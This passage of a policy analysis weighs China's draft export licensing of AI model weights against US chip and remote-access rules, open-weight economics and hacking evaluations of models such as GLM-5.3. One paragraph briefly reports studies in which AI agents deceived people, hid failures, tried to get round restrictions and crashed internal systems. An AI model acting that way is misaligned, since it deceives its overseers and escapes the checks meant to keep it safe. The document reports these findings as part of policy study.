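The US government estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems at hacking. In the spring, CAISI had estimated a longer lag in general ability, about eight months, for DeepSeek V4, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. None of these tests measured actual crime or how much a beginner could do. In one Anthropic experiment, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer, but it was working with professional security researchers.

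### A limit as a delay

Since the main danger is that attackers get a model they would otherwise lack, it helps to treat a limit as a delay. Suppose a review holds a Chinese model back for *d* months. Suppose also that a comparable open model from elsewhere appears *s* months after the date on which the Chinese one would have come out. Attackers can use the Chinese model after *d* months or the other one after *s* months, whichever comes first, so

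time gained ≤ min(*d*, *s*).

Both sets of numbers in this table are illustrative.

| | Review, *d* | Substitute, *s* | Most the world can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short review, slow substitute | 2 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| Long hold, quick substitute | 12 months | 3 months | 3 months |

In the first case, officials could double the gain by extending the review to four months. In the second, the last nine months of the hold gain nothing, because attackers use the substitute while legitimate users wait for the model.

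The actual gain may be smaller than the formula implies. A thief might steal the model during the review, or its developer might sell access through an API with poor safeguards. A slightly weaker open model may also be good enough for most crimes, which would make the effective *s* shorter than a comparison of top scores suggests.

The current value of *s* is hard to estimate because CAISI's summary of scores and Z.ai's own table include Chinese open models and American closed ones, but no open models from outside China. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June, and in September it called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking. So the non-Chinese open models were behind, but by an unknown amount. The recent ones The Next Web describes, from Mistral and Cisco, are specialised tools for filtering content and finding flaws in code. As a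 rough guess, *s* is more likely to be several months than several weeks.

The figure could also change quickly, because it depends on what companies choose to release as well as on what they can build. Since February, Anthropic has had a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.2, but it keeps the weights private. If an American developer published the weights of a similar model, *s* would fall to zero.

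If a limit covers only one Chinese company, *s* is already short. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which is better at hacking, by 27 July, and has since done so, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Holding back GLM-5.2 alone would have gained about six weeks at most. To gain more time, a limit has to cover all the leading Chinese developers.

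If every model went through a two-month review, the gap between closed and open models would lengthen by up to two months. The gap that AISI puts at 4 to 7 months could grow to 6 to 9 months, close to what it measured in 2025. The added time would not build up over successive releases, because each model would be delayed by the same two months.

### What defenders could do with the time

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and gave selected partners early access. It also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release before.

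Two weeks is enough time to warn the maintainers of some important programs, and perhaps for them to fix the worst flaws, but it was evidently too short to produce reliable safeguards, given what Anthropic found a month later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models that are best at hacking.

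Anthropic's longer head start gave defenders time to find many flaws, but fixing them is slower. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available, according to Fasano and colleagues. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 97, about 6 per cent. More patches surely followed, but users then have to install them, and a hospital with old equipment may take months or never do it.

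A delay therefore helps most when defenders have the model and attackers do not. If a review keeps the model from everyone, defenders can still improve their backups and install existing patches, but they cannot use the model to look for flaws that attackers will soon be able to find with it. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have these tools too, and a programme limited to large companies would leave many of them out.

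The benefit of delaying a release also depends on who learns of the flaws. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Z.ai took down its public ledger of vulnerabilities GLM-5.3 had identified and said that future findings would appear through state databases. If Chinese officials learned of a flaw during a review and kept it to themselves, foreign defenders would gain nothing from the delay. They might even be worse off, because the Chinese government would know about a weakness that they did not.

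### What the October draft could reduce

If MOFCOM grants the automatic licence for open release as quickly as it promises, *d* would be a few days at most. The world would gain no more time than that unless officials respond to the developer's report by asking for a delay.

The limits may make advanced AI safer. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and controllability, and that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. The automatic licence does not settle that balance.

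The draft's thresholds also pick out the wrong models if the concern is hacking. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, well below the two-trillion limit, while Kimi K3 is above the limit but much worse at hacking. GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai built both on the same base model, so a rule based on size would treat them the same. The ranking test might cover GLM-5.3, but a model's place in a general ranking is weak evidence of how well it can attack a browser.

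An ordinary licence could do more to limit private transfers. Officials could refuse to let a company send an unpublished model to a foreign army or a front company, which could delay the recipient's access for years. But few criminals get their models through private transfers, since they can download a good one for free. The benefit depends on Chinese companies having unpublished models that are clearly better than any public one.

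Export controls would not directly prevent the theft of a model, because a thief would bypass licensing and the export catalogue does not set rules for how developers protect their files. The controls could still help a little, because fewer licences would mean fewer private copies abroad from which a model could be stolen.

The case for the draft is strongest for specialised hacking tools. The security firm 360 said in June that its Tulongfeng system, which combines AI models with security data and automated tools, could find vulnerabilities as well as Mythos. Nobody has independently verified that claim. Companies sell this kind of product to known customers and have little reason to publish it, so an export ban or licence could keep it from most foreign attackers until an equivalent is available elsewhere. The benefit shrinks as general models improve, because banning exports of the specialised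 tool protects very little once attackers can do the same work with a downloaded general model such as GLM.

The exemption for API use is reasonable in principle, because the developer can still intervene. But MOFCOM's answers, as published by IT之家, include no safety condition for the exemption. A company could offer foreigners a model that is strong at hacking, with hardly any filters, and remain outside the controls. Even before outsiders could download Kimi K3, its safeguards had failed to stop it from helping.

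The limits mostly don't address the risk that AI could help someone make pathogens more dangerous. The draft would ban exports of techniques for doing this, as Akin describes, but that ban covers the laboratory methods. None of the AI entries depends on how much a model could help someone use those methods.

The most useful effect so far may be that developers have changed their models. After the proposal, Tencent and Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of their newest models, and Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship private. When a company leaves material on offensive hacking out of the training data, the protection remains in the released weights and does not expire after *d* months. Xiaojian Li of the safety firm Fangcun AI told Bloomberg that this is cost-effective but cannot remove the risk completely. Outside testers should check how much weaker the hacking abilities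 are, because a company under political pressure has a reason to exaggerate the change. Z.ai's delay in August came before the draft, so these companies may have become more careful for their own reasons.

### What the draft leaves untouched

An export rule applies when technology leaves the country. It would not stop a criminal in Shenzhen from using a Chinese model to attack a Chinese hospital, even though MOFCOM's argument begins with attacks on critical infrastructure.

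It also does not apply to models that only their developers use. A Chinese developer could have an accident like OpenAI's in July with a model it never intended to sell. According to The Straits Times, Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. It found no evidence that any agent had escaped its operators' control. The technical papers that Colville reviewed describe agents that used network access their sandboxes already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox.

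Such an accident might also stay secret. Chinese companies must report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and American federal law does not guarantee public disclosure either. Export controls could make this problem slightly worse. If licences become slow or uncertain, a developer may let only its own engineers use its strongest model. Foreign testers could not then examine the model, and no Chinese rule yet requires anyone to test it for dangerous abilities.

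## Effects on Chinese companies, foreign users and rivalry with the United States

Chinese models have many users abroad, and the limits would do the most harm to those who could not easily replace the models. The available figures measure how popular the models are, but do not show how many users are that dependent on them.

### How much the world uses Chinese models

The largest figure is the NDRC's count of more than ten billion downloads worldwide. That is more than one for every person on earth, so most of them cannot represent new users. A company that runs a model on 100 servers may download it 100 times, and automated tests may download it again each time they run. The total presumably also includes downloads inside China. The count can also understate use, because a foreign cloud company may need only one download to serve a million customers.

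Counts of API calls reflect actual use more closely, and by this measure Chinese products held the top five places worldwide in August. But a request to sort one email counts as much as a request to write a program, and the counts leave out people who run downloaded models on their own machines.

Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charged 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens for its new flagship in October. Among American models, GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same and Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. A coding job that reads three million tokens and writes one million would therefore cost 16 dollars with Kimi or Sol and 32 dollars with Opus. The best Chinese models are no longer always cheaper than American ones, although others still are by a wide margin, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro was in AISI's hacking test. Prices per token can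 mislead, because one model may need far more tokens or attempts than another to finish the same job.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is good enough to compete on quality as well as price. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one index, gave it 55 points, according to Willison. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and three other American flagship models scored 53.

Companies' revenue figures rarely show where their customers are. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that Moonshot's annualised revenue passed 1 billion dollars in August and that the company wants to reach 2 billion by the end of the year. It doesn't separate revenue in China from revenue abroad. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reports that Alibaba's AI cloud and computing business took in nearly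 61 billion yuan, about 9 billion dollars, between July and September. But Chan also quotes a Beijing consultant who says that a significant part of Alibaba's AI cloud revenue comes from China.

Many API customers could leave quickly. Willison tried Kimi with a program that works with any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and he only had to enter Moonshot's address, an access key and the name of the model. A business with similar software could change suppliers in an afternoon, though it would need longer to check that the new model works as well. Customers who have retrained an open model on their own data, or who must keep their data on their own machines, would find it harder to leave, because the most capable open models are Chinese.

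### What open release earns and what it costs

ChinaTalk credits openness with winning Chinese developers trust, users and brand recognition, and with making them real competitors to American laboratories. Users have a practical reason for that trust, because nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch off a model they have downloaded. This probably seemed more important after the American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June.

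Developers that publish their models also benefit from unpaid work by outside programmers, who adapt the models to other chips, compress them and write tools for them. The developers can use what these programmers publish, but companies keep many of their improvements private. The value of this work is hard to estimate.

Publishing a model's weights can reduce its developer's revenue. Suppose it costs 4 dollars to generate a million tokens of the model's output, and the developer charges 10 dollars to recover the cost of training. Once the weights are public, a cloud company can charge 5 dollars and still make a profit, because it didn't pay for the training. The developer then has to cut its price or lose customers.

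Moonshot reduces this problem by selling access to a model before publishing its weights. It put K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October and promised the full weights by 4 November, giving it a 12-day head start. It also sells a version that runs two to three times faster, at twice the price for most uses. Twelve days is much too short to earn back the cost of a training run, so Moonshot must expect many customers to stay for speed or convenience.

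A developer loses less revenue by releasing its model openly if it cannot serve all its customers anyway. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, says that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July. In October it apologised for limiting use after an update. Customers it turned away could use K3 through a foreign host once the weights were public. Moonshot earned little or nothing from them, but it would have earned nothing from them with a closed model either, and they were using Kimi instead of a competitor's model.

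### Would the limits give away China's main advantage?

One view is that Beijing would be giving up Chinese developers' main advantage over their American rivals. They cannot match the Americans in chips, so they have competed by offering models that anyone can inspect and change. If foreign engineers come to expect delays or refusals, they may start building on something else, and the developers would lose users, unpaid help with their models, and reputation. Bloomberg's October report in The Straits Times seems to go too far in its broader claim that the restrictions on very large models are likely to hamper development, since the draft would let a company train a model of any size at home.

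The other view is that the market was already moving towards selling access while keeping the technology in China. The newest models are too big for most users to run, so nearly everyone will rent them from somebody. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the three-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about three terabytes and would need at least 22 of Nvidia's H200 chips to hold them. Investors also want revenue. Moonshot recently raised money at a valuation of about 50 billion dollars and may list in Hong Kong early in 2027, according to Mint.

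Developers have made different choices since October. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered open releases and overseas licences within a week of the draft, and Moonshot promised to release the weights of a model well above the size threshold. Alibaba launched its latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November and kept the weights private. But Alibaba already sold closed models before the draft, and its large cloud business earns more when customers have to use its models there. The companies' business models explain these choices at least as well as the draft does.

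Moonshot's timing looks like the rush that ChinaTalk expected, because weights published by 4 November would be public before the revised catalogue took effect. However, Moonshot also opened K3 to testers and customers in July before publishing its weights, when there was no draft to give it a reason to hurry.

The draft also probably did not cause Moonshot to weaken the hacking abilities of its new model, K3.1 Pro. The company says it removed cyber-related material from the training data. On the company's own test, the model scored 81 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the change. K3.1 Pro came out one week after the draft, which is too little time to prepare new data and retrain a model of that size. Moonshot may have expected the rules because of the ministries' earlier consultations, or it may have reacted to foreign criticism of K3.

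Foreign hosting gives the second view only limited support. Amazon needs no permission to host a model whose weights are public, but Alibaba would probably need an ordinary licence to put a restricted closed model on Amazon's cloud. The draft makes it easy to sell a closed model from servers in China, but it therefore gives developers that want foreign clouds to host their models a reason to publish the weights.

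The share prices of Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax are a poor test of either view. Within six weeks of the draft, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned, Washington had restricted rented computing power and Reuters had reported that GLM-5.5 was late, so a fall over the whole autumn would reflect these events as well as the draft. The first trading days after the announcement on Friday 16 October would isolate the draft's effect better, but investors had known since July that officials were considering limits. Moonshot's valuation is also weak evidence, because its investors may have agreed on the price before the draft appeared.

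Most of the troubles companies have described since then come from a lack of chips. Alibaba warned that the American rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, according to Chan. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, and people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that it was moving computing power to training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said the chip shortage had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year. These reports are not evidence that the Chinese draft has harmed the companies.

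### Where developers can train and run their models

The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell its best chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence, and that they were ordering few of them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Many developers instead rented better chips in places like Malaysia and Indonesia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had earlier advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A new rule restricting remote access to advanced chips departs from that advice, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

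BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

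A rough calculation shows how little training that allows. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a large training run might use 40 per cent of that. With 750 chips, the developer gets

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At this speed, training one would take about 6.7 × 10⁷ seconds, or a little over two years. Lower precision could roughly halve the time, but no developer can wait even a year for a flagship model while its competitors release two.

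The limit is much less of a problem for running a finished model. If each copy of K3.1 Pro needs at least 22 H200s, then 750 of them could hold at most 34 copies, and somewhat fewer in practice because users' conversations also take up memory. A developer could serve a modest number of foreign customers with these. It could not avoid the limit by spreading a larger service over several data centres, because BIS counts sites that share work as one.

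Chinese companies cannot easily avoid the rule by using intermediaries either. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it also covers customers who train or provide models for Chinese companies, and affiliates whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A start-up could move its headquarters abroad permanently, but China's outbound investment rules make that harder. Chinese companies are already looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local firms with no obvious ties to China, according to the Wall Street Journal.

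Data centres that already rent this much power to Chinese companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and BIS will decide case by case, VOA reports. Bankers are reconsidering a plan to finance chips that a Singaporean company, Aolani Cloud, would buy to serve ByteDance. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access for Chinese laboratories. A court might still limit the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not.

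The Chinese draft would regulate many of the same servers. The table shows how the two sets of rules would combine for a model in the draft's restricted class.

| Where the model runs | Chinese draft | American chip rules |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre in China | No export, so no licence | No sales of Nvidia's best chips; H200s need a licence |
| Developer's own data centre abroad | Automatic licence if the risk is controllable | Advanced chips need a licence because the owner is Chinese |
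| Rented servers in a foreign-owned data centre | Probably an ordinary licence to send the weights there | Licence needed above about 750 H100s |
| Foreign cloud that hosts published weights for foreign customers | No permission needed | The limit on renting to Chinese companies does not apply |

Beijing makes it easiest for a developer to use its own data centres abroad, but Washington makes it hard to install good chips in them. Foreign-owned data centres have the chips, but the developer may have to wait nine weeks for a Chinese licence to send its model there. If MOFCOM extended the automatic licence to foreign-owned servers, developers could at least use the 750 chips that Washington still allows without an American licence. If it refused, they would have to serve foreign customers from China or from their own centres fitted with Chinese chips. The decision matters less for training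 flagship models, because the American rule makes that nearly impossible on rented chips either way.

Both governments are therefore pushing developers towards Chinese hardware, but it is unclear whether there is enough. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, far fewer than its customers want. Its huge site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has around 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American data centre, according to Epoch AI figures reported by the Wall Street Journal. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. If this works, it would show that Chinese chips can handle a frontier training run, but not that Huawei can make enough for everyone. The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for that question.

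MOFCOM seems to want to avoid making the shortage worse. In its answers in IT之家, it promises automatic licences to companies that send AI chip designs abroad for manufacture. The American rule makes this harder by narrowing the ways foreign factories can show that they are allowed to make an advanced chip for a Chinese designer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

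### Foreign businesses and poorer countries

*China won't stop its AI from going global* finds little sign that ordinary foreign users will lose access. That seems right for anyone who uses an app or an API, or has already downloaded a model. The draft would mainly affect businesses that want to run unpublished weights on their own machines. They would have to wait for a licence and might not get the next version. A business that relies on an open model can protect itself by keeping a copy and testing a second supplier now.

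Some businesses may have turned to Chinese models because of the American shutdown in June. If the draft takes effect, their Chinese suppliers will also need their government's permission for some deliveries. Using one supplier from each country would help, unless both governments restrict exports at the same time.

For poorer countries, the draft matters less than the size and price of the models. A school system that needs a translator or a tutor can often use a small model, and small models rarely reach the draft's thresholds. Poorer countries that want the most capable models usually lack the hardware to run them, even if they can download the weights for free.

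MOFCOM says it supports poorer countries in building their AI abilities. It promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, when those exports are needed for capacity building, technology sharing or joint work on rules. The ministry does not say whether members would get faster licences, fewer forms or an exemption, or whether an ordinary sale to a private hospital would count as capacity building. The ministry would also have to prevent companies in non-member countries from getting restricted weights through a member, so easier exports might come with strict conditions on passing the technology on.

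American rules make such a promise less useful. Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need an American licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and meets reporting requirements. Indonesia could therefore receive a Chinese model easily and still be unable to buy the chips to run it. It could rent chips from an American cloud company in the country or use the Chinese developer's API, but it would depend on a foreign company for something it had hoped to run itself. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department has also said it may impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. A government would have to weigh that threat before letting Chinese developers build large data centres on its territory.

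### American competitors and measures against Chinese models

Fewer open Chinese models would help some American companies and hurt others. Developers that sell closed models would face less pressure to cut prices. Cloud companies would have fewer free models to host, and start-ups would lose a cheap base for their products. An American developer that published a strong open model might gain the most, because it could attract users looking for a replacement.

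American developers are also making it harder for Chinese ones to learn from their models, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes this and the chip rule as a double attack on methods Chinese developers have long relied on. China does not have a lead in AI, and if distillation gets harder, its models may improve more slowly, which would give Beijing less reason to worry about losing one.

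In January 2025 US Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. That June, members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models. In October 2026 Bloomberg listed "potential US sanctions" among the Chinese industry's worries. In November Bessent said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

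A rule for federal agencies would be fairly easy to enforce, because the government controls its own purchases. Sanctions on a developer could stop American companies from paying for its API or hosting its models. A general ban on Chinese weights would be much harder to enforce, since millions of people can copy the files and a retrained version may carry a different name. It would also do little about the foreign hackers Bessent is worried about.

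An American ban and a Chinese export limit would both reduce the use of Chinese models in the United States. If Washington closed its market first, Beijing would give up less by keeping the technology at home. Something similar has already happened with robots. In July the Federal Communications Commission banned foreign humanoid and four-legged robots. On 30 November China announced that exports of certain robots, parts and software would require licences from 29 December, according to UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026).

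The Chinese controls could do more damage in robotics than in AI models. The same report cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the actuators for one humanoid robot, which move its joints, cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 on average from elsewhere. An American robot maker needs new actuators for every robot it builds, whereas a company that has already downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it.

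### The AI dialogue since September

In September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November 2026, while the Chinese government said in November (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also used different names for the dialogue, because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

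Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to use their AI dialogue to exchange good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He was speaking shortly before the presidents' third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen. Such an exchange would be useful to China, which has no capability tests of its own in force. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent also planned to move the dialogue forward in Shenzhen.

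The presidents met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only a more general remark, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. None of these accounts describes a formal session of the AI dialogue or any discussion of China's export draft.

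The incident channel could still be valuable without a wider agreement. If an American laboratory's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, officials in Beijing would want to hear quickly that nobody had ordered it. But the channel depends on whether companies tell their own governments about incidents and whether those governments are willing to report embarrassing ones.

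### When matching controls could help

China proposes to require licenses for exporting model weights, while the United States mainly controls chips. The American control list included an entry for the weights of advanced closed models, but BIS formally removed it in November, about a month after China proposed a similar control with the same compute threshold. Washington can still act against a single model, as it did in June, but no longer has a standing rule on weights that an agreement could build on.

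Suppose both governments considered holding back the weights of any model that was very good at hacking. A government that expects the other to hold back will do the same if the safety gained from joint restraint is worth more to it than the users and influence it could gain by releasing alone. If the safety is worth less, it will release even if it trusts the other's promise. A government that expects the other to release would lose users by holding back and be no safer, since attackers could use the other country's model. So even when both would prefer joint restraint, each needs a good reason to believe the other will keep its promise.

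An agreement is therefore more likely if it covers only a few very dangerous models for a short time, because that keeps *M* small. It would also need to include any other country whose developers could publish an equivalent model. A breach through open release would be public, so each government would know about it within hours, but neither could easily check whether the other had secretly given a model's weights to an ally.

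Both sides would also need to use similar tests. If China restricted models by size and the United States by hacking ability, each could claim to be keeping its promise while releasing models the other considered dangerous. British and American testers have already measured how well several Chinese models can hack, and the two sides could build on that work. Beijing would have to help design the tests and accept them, and the Americans would have to submit their own models to them.

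American controls on chips could strengthen China's industry in the long run. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American rule on rented chips an abuse of export controls, a month after it had justified its own draft partly by pointing to the controls of other major economies. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter American limits could push Chinese companies to take domestic chips more seriously, though she expects progress to take a while. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the performance gap with American models to widen in the near term, but he also expects China's industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If he is right, each new chip control gives the United States a temporary lead but makes an offer to lift controls worth less to Beijing in later talks.

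Secrecy would make this worse, because American testers would know less about Chinese models if developers kept their best weights at home, and officials who cannot examine a rival's model tend to assume it is dangerous. They might then tighten the chip rules further, which would give Beijing another reason to keep its models at home. Regular exchanges of test results could interrupt that cycle without a treaty, and they are probably the most the current American government would accept. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
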